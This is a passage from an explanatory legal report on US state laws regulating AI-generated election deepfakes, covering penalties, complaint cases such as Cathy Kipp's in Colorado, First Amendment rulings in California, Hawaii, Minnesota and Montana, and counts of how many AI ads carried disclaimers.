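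Colorado's rules also help when a campaign denies using AI, as the group behind the Bridget Brink ad did in Michigan. *8 Colo. Code Regs. § 1505-6-25* creates a presumption that generative AI created or altered a communication. The accused can rebut it, and it ends once they have answered the complaint at a hearing. The division can therefore start a case without proof of how someone made the video, but it may need that proof to win.

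### Fines and prison terms

The table lists the main penalties in eight states. Where a law sets both a fine and a jail or prison term, a court can usually impose either or both.

| Law | Type | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Civil | At least $100, or at least 10% of the money spent on promoting the deepfake |
| Florida | Criminal | Up to $1,000 and one year in jail |
| Louisiana, campaign ads | Criminal | Up to $2,000 and two years in prison |
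| Louisiana, campaign calls | Civil | Up to $2,500, then up to $5,000 for later violations |
| Maryland | Criminal | Up to $5,000 and five years in prison |
| Minnesota | Criminal | Up to $1,000 and 90 days in jail for most first offences |
| Oregon | Civil | Up to $10,000 |
| Texas | Criminal | Up to $4,000 and one year in jail |
| Wisconsin | Civil | Up to $1,000 per violation |

Most of these fines are small compared with the price of advertising. Michigan Values PAC spent $365,000 on its disputed cable ads against Brink. If a group spent that much on one unlabelled deepfake, the largest fine would add less than 3 percent to its costs in Oregon and about half of one percent in Louisiana.

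Colorado avoids this problem by tying the fine to spending. On a $365,000 campaign the minimum would be $36,500, and the hearing officer can go higher depending on how widely the fake spread. The minimum for a post that nobody paid to promote is only $100, even if millions of people see it, though the hearing officer could still impose more.

Prison is a more serious threat to the people who run a campaign, but prosecutors have to prove more to get a conviction. Louisiana's penalty applies when a violator damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, and Maryland's requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition.

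Prosecutors also have to consider how a case would look. Louisiana's district attorneys are elected, and one who charged a rival party's campaign in October would face accusations of interfering in the race. Waiting until after the vote avoids that but doesn't help the candidate. Even an immediate charge wouldn't remove the ad, because a charge only starts a case.

A complaint can still have an effect before officials decide anything. Patrick's campaign took down its ads the day after Goodwin filed hers.

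### Maryland's power to correct and remove false information

Maryland's law also lets election officials respond to false information while people are still voting. The state administrator of elections must publicly correct false information about voting procedures, results or rights after receiving a credible report of it, and doesn't need a court's permission to do so. The State Board of Elections already has a rumour control page, so officials could publish a simple correction within hours.

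The administrator can also ask a court to order the removal of misinformation. This power took effect on June 1, 2026, together with the state's ban on certain deepfakes. The reporting system dates from a 2024 law. The public can use it to report misinformation, and officials can pass these reports to the attorney general.

The removal power has three main limits:

- **It needs a court order.** The administrator may meet the same delays as a candidate who sues.
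- **It doesn't apply to online services that host other people's posts.** The administrator can seek an order against the person who posted a fake, but not against Facebook or X for hosting it. If the account is anonymous, someone has to identify its owner first.
- **It doesn't cover every false claim about a candidate.** It is mainly useful against lies about how, when and where to vote.

An election administrator knows when the polls close and can immediately correct an AI video of the governor announcing that they will close three hours early. But if an AI video shows a candidate confessing to bribery, the administrator doesn't know whether the candidate took a bribe, and would seem to be taking sides by publicly clearing the candidate of corruption.

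It is less clear whether the administrator must act on the second video. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* cites the legislature's summary of the bill, which lists deepfakes alongside misinformation as possible subjects of a credible report. A candidate could use that wording to ask for a public statement that the video is fake. The statement would concern only the recording, so it would be narrower than a ruling on the bribery accusation.

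A removal order against the governor video would also be easier to defend in court. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Court has not said anything similar about false claims about candidates.

A correction also has to reach the people who saw the fake. Someone who decides not to vote because of a video has little reason to check a state website first.

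### How Colorado handles a complaint

Colorado has one of the more detailed procedures, and a complaint about an AI video of a state senator went through most of it in 2026. The table below lists the deadlines from FindLaw's copy of the complaint statute. Its last column shows how they applied to that complaint, which state senator Cathy Kipp filed.

| Step | Deadline | Kipp's complaint |
|---|---|---|
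| Filing | 180 days after the person learned, or should have learned, of the violation | August 5 |
| First review by the Elections Division | 10 business days | August 19 |
| Division decides whether to take the case to a hearing officer | 30 days | Due by September 18 |
| Hearing | Within 30 days, plus 30 more if a party asks, or longer for good cause | Due by October 18, or November 17 with one extension |
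| Ruling | None in the complaint statute | Reported on November 25 |

The hearing dates assume that the division used all its time and filed on September 18. On that schedule, a single ordinary extension could delay the hearing until two weeks after the election. If everyone took the full time allowed, a person who complained after August 20 couldn't count on a hearing before November 3, even without an extension.

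The division can end a case early in two ways. It can ask the deputy secretary of state to dismiss a complaint that is late, too vague or unsupported by facts. It can also give the accused ten business days to correct a violation, such as a failure to disclose required information. A campaign could argue that this includes a missing AI disclaimer. The statute describes the correction as an amendment to a report, so legislators probably had campaign finance filings in mind. But if the division accepted the argument, a candidate might get a label on the ad within about a month, before the state could impose a fine.

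A complainant has very little control over the case. The division investigates and then prosecutes it, and the complainant is never a party. A complainant who disagrees with the division's arguments can only ask the hearing officer for permission to file a brief. Before hearing an appeal, a court might also require the complainant to show that the decision harmed them, and filing the complaint doesn't by itself show this.

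A campaign can ask the secretary of state for an advisory opinion before it runs an ad, but the secretary can decline to give one. Following the opinion is a defence if someone later complains.

The agency's deadlines don't get shorter as an election approaches, but Colorado's courts must hear a candidate's request for an injunction against a deepfake "at the earliest practical time". A candidate who mainly wants a fast decision therefore has a better chance of getting one in court, despite the cost.

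### The complaint about the Cathy Kipp video

In June 2026, the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank in Colorado, posted a 45-second AI video to several social media accounts. The institute was campaigning against Proposition NN, a ballot measure to let the state spend some tax revenue on public education instead of refunding it. Kipp, a Democrat from Fort Collins, had sponsored the bill that put the measure on the ballot.

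In the video, an AI version of Kipp works as a grocery clerk. According to Wilson, the clerk refuses to give a customer his change and says harshly that management has decided to keep all change to fund education. A narrator then says that the measure would keep people's tax refunds forever and asks how that is fair. For about three seconds, small type on the screen reads, "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

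Kipp had co-sponsored the deepfake law in 2024 as a member of the state House. She was running for re-election when she filed her complaint on August 5, the 90th day before the general election. Wilson reported that she called it "disturbing and wrong" to use AI to fake a person without their consent. Colorado's law, however, requires a label rather than consent.

A spokesperson for the secretary of state called it the first complaint "filed within the statutory timeframe required for consideration". This suggests the office turned away earlier complaints because of when people filed them. But the law's 60-day and 90-day windows limit when someone may distribute an unlabelled deepfake, and people have 180 days to complain. The Independence Institute would have struggled to defend itself on timing, because it posted the video in June, during the window before the June 30 primary, and the video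 was still online on August 24, during the window before the general election.

The division opened its investigation on August 19, the last day allowed for its first review. In September it took up the complaint and wrote that deepfakes "sow confusion and distrust in government and media", according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). The division found that the Independence Institute had left out the clear and conspicuous disclaimer the law requires.

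The label was inadequate. The state's rules allow officials to accept substantial compliance, but the institute replaced the required sentence with a joke set in much smaller type than the video's other text. The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed with the division that the label was deficient.

Cowles dismissed the complaint anyway, because the law doesn't apply to satire or parody. The law doesn't define either term, so he had to decide what they meant. The division argued that the video was political advocacy, not satire, and that it didn't parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. David Lane, the institute's lawyer, argued that no reasonable person would believe the events in the video were real.

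Neither of the division's arguments is very strong. Satire often has a political purpose, and an exemption that excluded advocacy would protect almost nothing in a campaign. The video also exaggerates something that Kipp really did. She sponsored a measure to let the state keep people's refunds, and her AI double keeps a customer's change. The division had a better point about the small label, but under an exemption for satire, a satirical video doesn't need a label.

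The ruling therefore helps campaigns that make their deepfakes funny. A serious fake of Kipp announcing a tax rise would need a large, unattractive notice, but a comic one might not need any. The legislature may have intended this, since few people would believe that a state senator works at a supermarket checkout. The ruling is harder to apply to a fake that mixes a joke with a believable false quotation.

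Kipp can't file the same complaint again, but the case may not be over. Under the complaint statute, the deputy secretary of state can review a hearing officer's ruling, and a state district court can review the final decision. If Kipp had won, the minimum fine would have been $100 unless the institute had paid to promote the video.

Focal News reported the dismissal on November 25, which was 22 days after voters approved Proposition NN. Two other deepfake complaints in Colorado were still awaiting review.

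News coverage sometimes overstated the case's legal weight. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* is right that the case was new, but the Elections Division brought it before a hearing officer in an administrative proceeding, not in court. It would become a court case only if someone asked a district court to review the result. CBS News also called it "precedent-setting", but a hearing officer's ruling doesn't bind a court. Other hearing officers may still follow Cowles's reasoning because they have little other guidance.

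The complaint moved fairly quickly by Colorado's standards. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Open and active cases*, a list of campaign finance proceedings, includes a 2025 case in which the division filed on June 19 and the hearing date was August 19, 61 days later. That step normally has a 30-day limit. In a case against the group Unite for Colorado, a hearing officer ruled in November 2022 on a complaint made in August 2021. Six weeks after the ruling, an order set it aside and sent the case to a new hearing officer. The case was still on the list in 2025.

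### Complaints in other states

Montana's commissioner received three complaints about AI mailers on April 28 and May 4, 2026, before the state's June 2 primary. He had five days to check that a complaint met the basic requirements, but far longer to decide it. In the *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus* (2026), he explained that he tends to accept complaints at first to avoid disadvantaging voters without lawyers.

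Most of the delay came from waiting for the accused to reply. Gallus first asked for a response by May 8, extended the deadline to May 18 and then extended it again, partly because the committee behind the mailers had sued the state. He received the response on August 10 and concluded on August 20 that the mailers, which used images such as oversized pronoun buttons and money flowing through petrol nozzles, were satire. He wrote that he needed no further facts. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute announced in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* that he would dismiss all three complaints.

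An agency could probably have decided cases like these much sooner. The commissioner had the mailers from the start and didn't need secret documents to judge whether they were funny. A short response deadline and an early ruling on whether the satire exemption applied might have settled the complaints before the primary. That would have helped the candidates and, just as much, the committee, which spent more than three months under investigation for lawful mailers.

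Hermani reported that AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in Michigan by July 13. This was probably the one Brink's supporter filed.

There was also a possible test of Arizona's deepfake law in September 2026 in the East Valley, the suburbs around Mesa. Walker included it among the legal complaints over campaign deepfakes but did not report a filing date or result. Joseph Chaplik's case, also from Arizona, was a lawsuit from the start.

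### Days from complaint to decision

| Complaint | Filed in 2026 | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, three complaints about mailers | April 28 and May 4 | Found to be satire on August 20 | 114 and 108 |
| Colorado, Cathy Kipp | August 5 | Dismissed as satire, reported on November 25 | Up to 112 |
| Colorado, two other complaints | Date not reported | Awaiting review on November 25 | – |
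| Michigan, Brink's supporter | Summer | Under review when last reported | – |
| Texas, Vikki Goodwin | September 19 | No charges reported by early December | – |
| Wisconsin, AI image of Rebecca Cooke | October | No decision reported | – |

Oregon's investigation of Jonathan Lockwood, which was under way in July, also had no reported result.

Officials are known to have decided only Montana's three complaints before election day, November 3. The candidates there complained as the primary approached, but the decision came 79 days after it. None of the complaints in the table is known to have led to a fine or a criminal charge.

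These cases are too few to show how long a typical complaint takes. The Colorado and Montana cases were among the first under new laws, and officials may work faster once they have earlier rulings to follow. A complaint about a fake that is clearly not satire might also be simpler to decide, though the agency would still have to wait for a response and hold a hearing if the campaign contested it.

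At the faster Montana pace of 108 days, a person would have had to complain by July 18 to get a decision by November 3, but a law with a 90-day window didn't apply to general election ads until August 5.

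## How the laws fare against free speech challenges

A campaign accused of running an unlawful election deepfake can argue that the law violates the First Amendment. Federal judges accepted that argument against a California law in 2025 and against laws in Hawaii and Montana in 2026. Minnesota's ban is still in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional.

### False speech and strict scrutiny

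The First Amendment protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and it refused to treat false speech as generally unprotected. Governments can still punish fraud and defamation because those lies do definite harm. Fraud causes a loss to someone who relied on the lie, and defamation damages someone's reputation.

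Many election deepfakes fit neither category. The Ossoff video, for example, may have cost him votes without defrauding or defaming anyone.

Two of the six justices in the *Alvarez* majority preferred a less strict test than the other four. That doesn't help the states much, because they also warned that prosecuting political lies is especially dangerous, since a prosecution could change the result of an election.

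A law is *content-based* if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Election deepfake laws are almost always content-based, because an official has to watch the video to learn whether it shows a candidate and whether the scene really happened. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a content-based law normally faces *strict scrutiny*, which means the state has to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest.

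Most laws fail this test, but the Supreme Court has upheld some. It let Tennessee keep campaigners away from polling place entrances in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992) and let Florida stop judicial candidates from personally asking for donations in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015).

Courts may be more likely to uphold label requirements than bans. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political ads tell viewers who paid for them. It applied a test called *exacting scrutiny*, which requires a substantial relation between the rule and a sufficiently important public interest. The Court reasoned that such notices inform voters and don't stop anyone from speaking.

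A state can argue that an AI disclaimer is like a "paid for by" disclaimer because both tell viewers where an ad came from. A challenger would reply that an AI disclaimer, unlike "paid for by", interferes with the ad's message by telling viewers not to believe what they see. The challenger can also cite *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule making professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached the charity. The Court treated the rule as content-based even though the required statement was true and useful.

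### California's AB 2839 and AB 2655

The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice criticises Harris. Governor Gavin Newsom singled it out as the kind of video the state's new law would forbid. Kohls sued the attorney general and the secretary of state over AB 2839. The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also post political humour, later joined him.

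AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It applied to fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and to fakes of election officials or voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the outcome. Anyone who received such a fake could sue.

Both sides agreed that the ban in AB 2839 had to pass at least strict scrutiny. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest. He cited the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which a fake President Biden urged people not to vote. But he held that the ban went much further than it needed to.

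The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as the worst form of content-based regulation. He also objected that the law set easier rules for broadcasters, websites and candidates who made fakes of themselves than for ordinary people.

California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that defamation requires actual harm and fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, whereas AB 2839 punished fakes that were only likely to cause harm. A privacy group that filed a brief supporting the state conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly" than existing rules against impersonation.

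Mendez then listed narrower measures that the state could have tried:

- It could have relied on existing claims such as defamation, privacy and copyright.
- It could have limited the law to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting.
- It could have let only candidates who suffered actual harm sue.
- It could have paid for public education or encouraged fact-checking.

The judge also found the law too vague. In his example, a satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could predict whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position, although the state had argued earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the video was real.

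The final order is narrower than most accounts suggest. It stops the attorney general, the secretary of state and people acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 against the three named plaintiffs. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court had sharply limited orders that protect people who haven't sued. So in principle a voter could still sue a different campaign under AB 2839, though that campaign would cite Mendez's reasoning in its defense. The state appealed, but the order was still in place in December 2026.

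A court struck down AB 2655, the platform law, on a ground unrelated to free speech. The law required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Candidates and officials could ask a court to order a platform to comply, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

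Mendez held that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble, but it declares that applying the law to any such provider would violate Section 230. Another platform that challenged the law could therefore expect to win quickly.

### Hawaii's Act 191

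Hawaii's law looked milder than California's because it allowed deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, challenged it in June 2025. O'Brien opposed Governor Josh Green and wanted to share an AI image of President Trump endorsing him, along with images of Green holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled". She said she would rather post nothing than add a label or risk prosecution.

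Act 191 applied to anyone who distributed a realistic fake "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. A first offence was a petty misdemeanor, and an offence committed with intent to cause violence was a felony. The disclaimer had to be at least as large as the largest text in the video and stay on screen throughout. If someone made the fake from existing footage, the disclaimer also had to tell viewers where to find the original.

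Judge Shanlyn Park granted the plaintiffs summary judgment on January 30, 2026, three days before the law's restrictions were due to resume for that year's elections. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she applied strict scrutiny because the law depended on a message's subject and treated broadcasters and online services differently from other speakers. She applied the same test to the disclaimer, so the option of labelling did not make the review more lenient.

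Like Mendez, Park found the state's interest compelling, but she noted that the record didn't show that legislators had considered any example of a deepfake damaging an election, or any alternative to restricting speech. Legislators had also linked deepfakes to electoral violence, but the research in the case didn't clearly support that link.

Park disagreed with Mendez on one point, viewpoint discrimination. She did not think Hawaii's law discriminated on its face, because it covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one. But she expected it to discriminate in practice, because a candidate has no reason to sue over a fake that wins votes.

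The law was also too broad. The state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message that only one person saw. Its definition of deceptive media included anything made with "digital technology", a term the law didn't define, so even a small edit might count. Park thought the word "risk" left speakers unsure what was legal and let officials pursue people they disliked.

Park's order bars the attorney general, the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecutor from enforcing Act 191 against anyone. It doesn't name the other counties' prosecutors, or the candidates and groups that the act lets sue, but any of them who prosecuted or sued under the act would have to explain why Park was wrong. The attorney general's department told Fox News that it was reviewing the decision. It is unclear whether the state appealed.

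### Whether missing satire exemptions doomed these laws

Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* told campaigns in June 2026 that courts overturned the California and Hawaii laws "over failure to include exemptions for satire", but the courts' opinions don't support that explanation.

California's law exempted satire only if it carried a notice saying that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody. In many videos, text at the required size would have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that such a notice "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the size rule, but he answered that the law would then single out jokes for labelling while leaving more harmful fakes unlabelled.

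The lack of a satire exemption counted against Hawaii's law because it helped the plaintiffs show that the law might apply to them and increased the amount of protected speech the law covered. But an exemption would not have resolved Park's other objections, which concerned the "risk" standard, the coverage of private messages and the alternatives the state hadn't tried. A state that copied either law and added a clear satire exemption would probably still lose before these judges.

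### Minnesota's two cases

Minnesota's law has survived for procedural reasons, although it might seem the easiest to overturn because it bans certain deepfakes even when they are labeled. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute brought the first case for Kohls and state representative Mary Franson, and on February 9, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block the law.

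The court held that Kohls had no *standing*, the personal stake needed to sue, because Minnesota's ban didn't apply to him. The state defines a deepfake as media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls had labelled the Harris video a parody and disclosed the digital editing, so the court found that no reasonable person would take it as fact.

Franson did have standing. She had shared Elon Musk's repost of the video on X, which gave no sign that it was a parody. The state argued that nobody would believe the video even without a label, but its own expert had testified that users often can't tell whether deepfakes are real, and there was evidence that a governor and a US senator had found this one realistic. However, Franson had waited more than 16 months to ask for an injunction. She pointed out that the legislature had amended the law in 2024, but the judges answered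 that the amendment changed only the timing rules and the penalties, which now include the loss of a state or local candidate's nomination or office.

The lawyers had told the judges they wanted guidance on the constitutional question. The court replied that it "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it doesn't need to decide.

The decision still helps Minnesota campaigns, because a clearly labeled parody now seems to fall outside the ban. In a petition for rehearing, the challengers objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the video's title, and that the statute's test is how realistic the video is, with no exception for a label beside it (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). A serious attack ad marked "AI-generated" is a harder case, because viewers would know that someone used AI but might still think the candidate had said the words.

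X Corp. filed the second case in 2025. Judge Laura Provinzino paused its constitutional claims while the Kohls appeal was pending but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That claim failed on December 2, 2025, according to FindLaw. X hadn't shown that it ever spread deepfakes with the intent that Minnesota's ban requires. Its lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument", Provinzino wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

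The intent requirement therefore protected the law from a platform's lawsuit, though X's free speech claims remained. The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the first case, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that the trial court has put that case on hold for possible coordination with X's. More than two years after the first suit, Minnesota's candidates and campaigns still don't know whether the ban is valid.

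### Montana and New Mexico

Dan Bartel, the former legislator behind Montana's disputed AI mailers, sued the attorney general, a county attorney and the state's campaign regulator in May 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that Montana's law favours some viewpoints, forces speakers to carry a government-written message and leaves too much to officials' judgment.

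State senator Janet Ellis, the law's main sponsor, defended it as a simple labelling rule. "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure," she said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. Carlson, one of the targeted candidates, told Drew that legislators should uphold the law or try to change it rather than look for ways around it.

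On September 16, Judge Susan Watters ruled that Montana's election deepfake law probably violates the First Amendment. The law covers AI content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either "or otherwise deceive a voter" (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A hostile fake therefore needs a label in cases where a flattering one might not. In *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026), a conservative commentary, Manney described the ruling as one about viewpoint discrimination, the same fault that Mendez found in California.

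The regulator's decision that the mailers were satire didn't end the lawsuit. Watters found that Bartel still had good reason to fear enforcement against his general election ads, Lutey reported.

The order is preliminary, and the law still applies to everyone except Bartel and his committee. The committee can therefore send an unlabelled fake of a candidate, but the candidate's supporters can't respond with an unlabelled fake of their own.

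In August 2026, The Babylon Bee also sued over New Mexico's disclosure law, which remained in force in December. California, Hawaii and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit, one of the federal appeals court regions, and the California and Hawaii opinions rely heavily on its precedents. New Mexico is in the Tenth Circuit. A judge there may find the earlier rulings persuasive but doesn't have to follow them.

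New Mexico's short pre-election windows help the state argue that it restricts speech only when candidates have little time to respond, although a 60-day window didn't save Montana's law.

### Whether a reply can work in time

Judges usually prefer that people answer false speech with true speech, which lawyers call *counterspeech*. The states' best argument is that counterspeech is too slow for deepfakes. Their experts told the California and Hawaii courts that deepfakes spread faster than anyone can respond and are "sticky", meaning that people remember them even after seeing a correction.

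The challengers' expert in Hawaii answered that the same is true of written lies, which a state generally can't ban. He cited research in which crowdsourced fact-checks reduced the spread of false posts. In California, another expert said that Community Notes (corrections that volunteers write on X) and X's chatbot Grok already work at scale.

Neither answer deals fully with a fake that appears two days before an election. A fact-check can slow a video's spread without reaching the people who have already seen it, and voters who learn the truth after voting can't change their ballots. But the two states were in a weak position to make this argument because their restrictions covered much more than the final days before an election. Hawaii's ran for about nine months of each election year, and California's, as Powers Gardner and Cleland note, could continue for 60 days after an election, when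 voting is over.

The burden of proof also mattered, because under strict scrutiny the state has to show that the alternatives would fail, and inconclusive evidence counts against it. Park acknowledged that the experts disagreed but still ruled without a trial, finding that counterspeech "appears to be a viable" alternative. Hawaii's expert agreed that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The Supreme Court has held that a state can't restrict speech merely because doing so is more efficient.

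Both judges also said that older laws might be enough, but the Biden robocalls offer little support for that view. New Hampshire charged the consultant behind them under its existing laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the national party hadn't approved the primary and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate on the ballot. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its rules on fake caller identification, but those rules don't apply to a video posted online.

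Two months after the acquittal, Mendez cited the robocalls to show that California's concern was real, but he did not discuss the verdict. A state defending a similar law could use the verdict as evidence that older statutes leave gaps, although the simplest remedy might be to fix the definition of a candidate.

### Labels that drown the joke and lawsuits that harass

States defend labels by arguing that voters have a right to know what is real and that a labelled ad can still convey its message. Satirists respond that parody works by closely resembling the original for a few seconds, and that a label reveals the imitation before the audience gets the joke.

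The Harris video gives some support to each side. Kohls voluntarily labelled it in its title, and this evidently didn't spoil the video, since people on X reposted it more than 240,000 times. But Musk omitted the label when he posted it. Satirists may find a label outside the video acceptable, but such a label is easily lost, which gives states a reason to want it on the screen.

On label size, Mendez relied on *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that would have covered 20 percent of a soft drink ad. By that measure, the label rules in Colorado and in California's AB 2355 look vulnerable, because both can require a notice that covers more than 20 percent of the picture.

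The dispute over private lawsuits is mainly about who may bring them. A state can argue that private suits keep partisan officials out of the decision and let the injured person act at once. Challengers reply that political opponents will sue to punish jokes. Judge Mendez agreed with the challengers about California's AB 2839, which he said let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". Judge Park cited the many possible plaintiffs under Hawaii's law as one reason The Babylon Bee could reasonably fear a lawsuit.

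Limiting suits to the depicted candidate answers much of that objection but not all of it, because a wealthy candidate can still use a lawsuit to wear down a critic. The early checks on frivolous suits in Michigan and Alabama reduce that risk, but both states also let voters' groups sue, as Hawaii did.

### Punishing deception whatever the technology

On election day 2026, Powers Gardner and Cleland argued that legislators should stop writing laws about AI. They wrote that using AI should generally not change whether conduct is lawful. A robocall giving the wrong election date does the same damage whether it uses a cloned voice or a hired actor.

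They would punish a short list of acts: lying about when, where or how to vote, impersonating a candidate or election official, inventing an endorsement, and hiding who paid for a message. The speaker would have to know that the message was false and intend to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The law would apply only shortly before an election, mainly to campaigns and the people they pay, and it would protect parody and news. Where disclosure is enough, they prefer it to a ban, as long as the same rule covers ads made without AI.

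This would spare officials from having to prove that an editor used AI, which is the whole dispute over the Bridget Brink ad in Michigan. Legislators also wouldn't have to rewrite the law when the tools change.

But leaving AI out of a statute doesn't by itself make it constitutional. AB 2839 covered anything "digitally created or modified", with or without AI, and was still struck down, as the two writers acknowledge. Their list also includes a hard case, Dawn O'Brien's planned image of Trump endorsing Josh Green. The endorsement is invented, and Park held that Hawaii couldn't apply its law to her. Whether a narrower law could apply to her would depend on whether she meant people to believe the endorsement was real.

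Powers Gardner and Cleland present the Texas ban as a better model because it requires intent to deceive and covers only the 30 days before an election. They concede that nobody has challenged it the way Kohls challenged California's. A Texas appeals court has struck down a broader neighboring provision, probably the rule against misstating a campaign communication's true source. If so, prosecutors can no longer use that rule against a cloned voice on the radio.

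### Drafting choices after the rulings

The table is based on the California and Hawaii opinions, which give the fullest reasoning. The last column is partly inference, since no court has upheld an election deepfake law after applying strict scrutiny.

| Feature | What the judges objected to | What would probably do better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A "risk" of harm, or fakes "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's prospects | Actual harm to a person, or false facts about how to vote |
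| Plaintiffs | Anyone who receives the fake | Candidates who suffered actual harm |
| Satire | No exemption, or one that requires a label | An exemption with no conditions |
| Label | A notice that can fill the screen | A short notice of fixed size |
| Speakers | Easier rules for candidates, broadcasters or websites | One rule for everyone the law covers |
| Audience | Private messages to one person | Public ads |

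A law limited to harmful fakes restricts less speech, but it favours praise over criticism, which was part of California's problem and apparently of Montana's. Extending the law to flattering fakes makes it neutral but restricts more speech. Legislators can partly avoid this trade-off by targeting deception about facts, such as the date of the election, because such a rule doesn't depend on which candidate benefits.

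*Don't California My Arizona*, a comparison by the law firm Holtzman Vogel, recommends Arizona's approach, which lets only the depicted person sue and offers candidates a court declaration that the video is fake instead of money. This approach avoids several of the faults in the table, and a declaration alone doesn't stop anyone from speaking. The firm calls the approach a success, but no court is known to have tested it.

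Plain labelling rules for political committees, such as California's AB 2355, have the strongest case for being judged under the milder test used for "paid for by" notices. They cover organisations that already carry such notices, and they apply regardless of whether an ad helps or hurts anyone. Mendez contrasted AB 2839's selective labels with a rule "broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled", but he didn't say that such a rule would survive, and he applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839's labels. Wisconsin's short, neutral notice seems easier to defend than Colorado's long one, although Wisconsin has no satire exemption.

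### Suing while a challenge is pending

Speakers can challenge a deepfake law long before an election because courts let them sue over speech they are afraid to publish. The Babylon Bee, for example, could challenge Hawaii's law almost eight months before its restrictions were due to return. A candidate normally can't sue until a fake exists. By October, the defendant may already have favourable court opinions to cite, and the candidate has a few days to answer them.

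A Minnesota candidate who sues over a deepfake three weeks before the vote can ask for an injunction, because the state's ban is in force. To get one, she has to show that she is likely to win, and her opponent will argue that the ban is unconstitutional. No appeals court has decided that question. She would have to defend the statute herself, without the attorney general's experts and staff.

The attorney general could join the case, but perhaps not in time. In federal court, a party who challenges a state law must notify the state's attorney general, who normally has 60 days to join. Before that period ends, the judge can't enter a final judgment striking down the law but can deny the injunction. With three weeks left before the election, that denial would effectively decide the dispute. A judge might also pause the case to wait for another court's ruling, as Judge Provinzino did with X's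 constitutional claims.

Montana's law also lets candidates sue. The September order stops officials from acting against Bartel's committee but doesn't mention candidate lawsuits, so a candidate the committee depicted could still file one. A judge would probably give great weight to Watters's opinion, and the candidate might spend the last weeks of the campaign paying to make an argument in court that the state had just lost.

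A candidate in either state has good reason to add a defamation or likeness claim where the facts allow it. Both claims rest on older law, so a judge can rule for the candidate on those grounds without deciding whether the deepfake statute is valid.

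## Whether disclaimers appear and whether they change what voters believe

Most of the AI ads that researchers found during the 2026 midterms had no AI disclaimer, though many may not have needed one. In experiments, people who see an AI label tend to believe the labelled material less. But labels also make people doubt things that are true, and some viewers never notice them.

### How many AI ads had a disclaimer

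The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, keeps the main count. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) gives the figures for May and September, and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives those for October.

| Count published in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
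|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | – |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 15 | 220 | More than $137 million | 73% |

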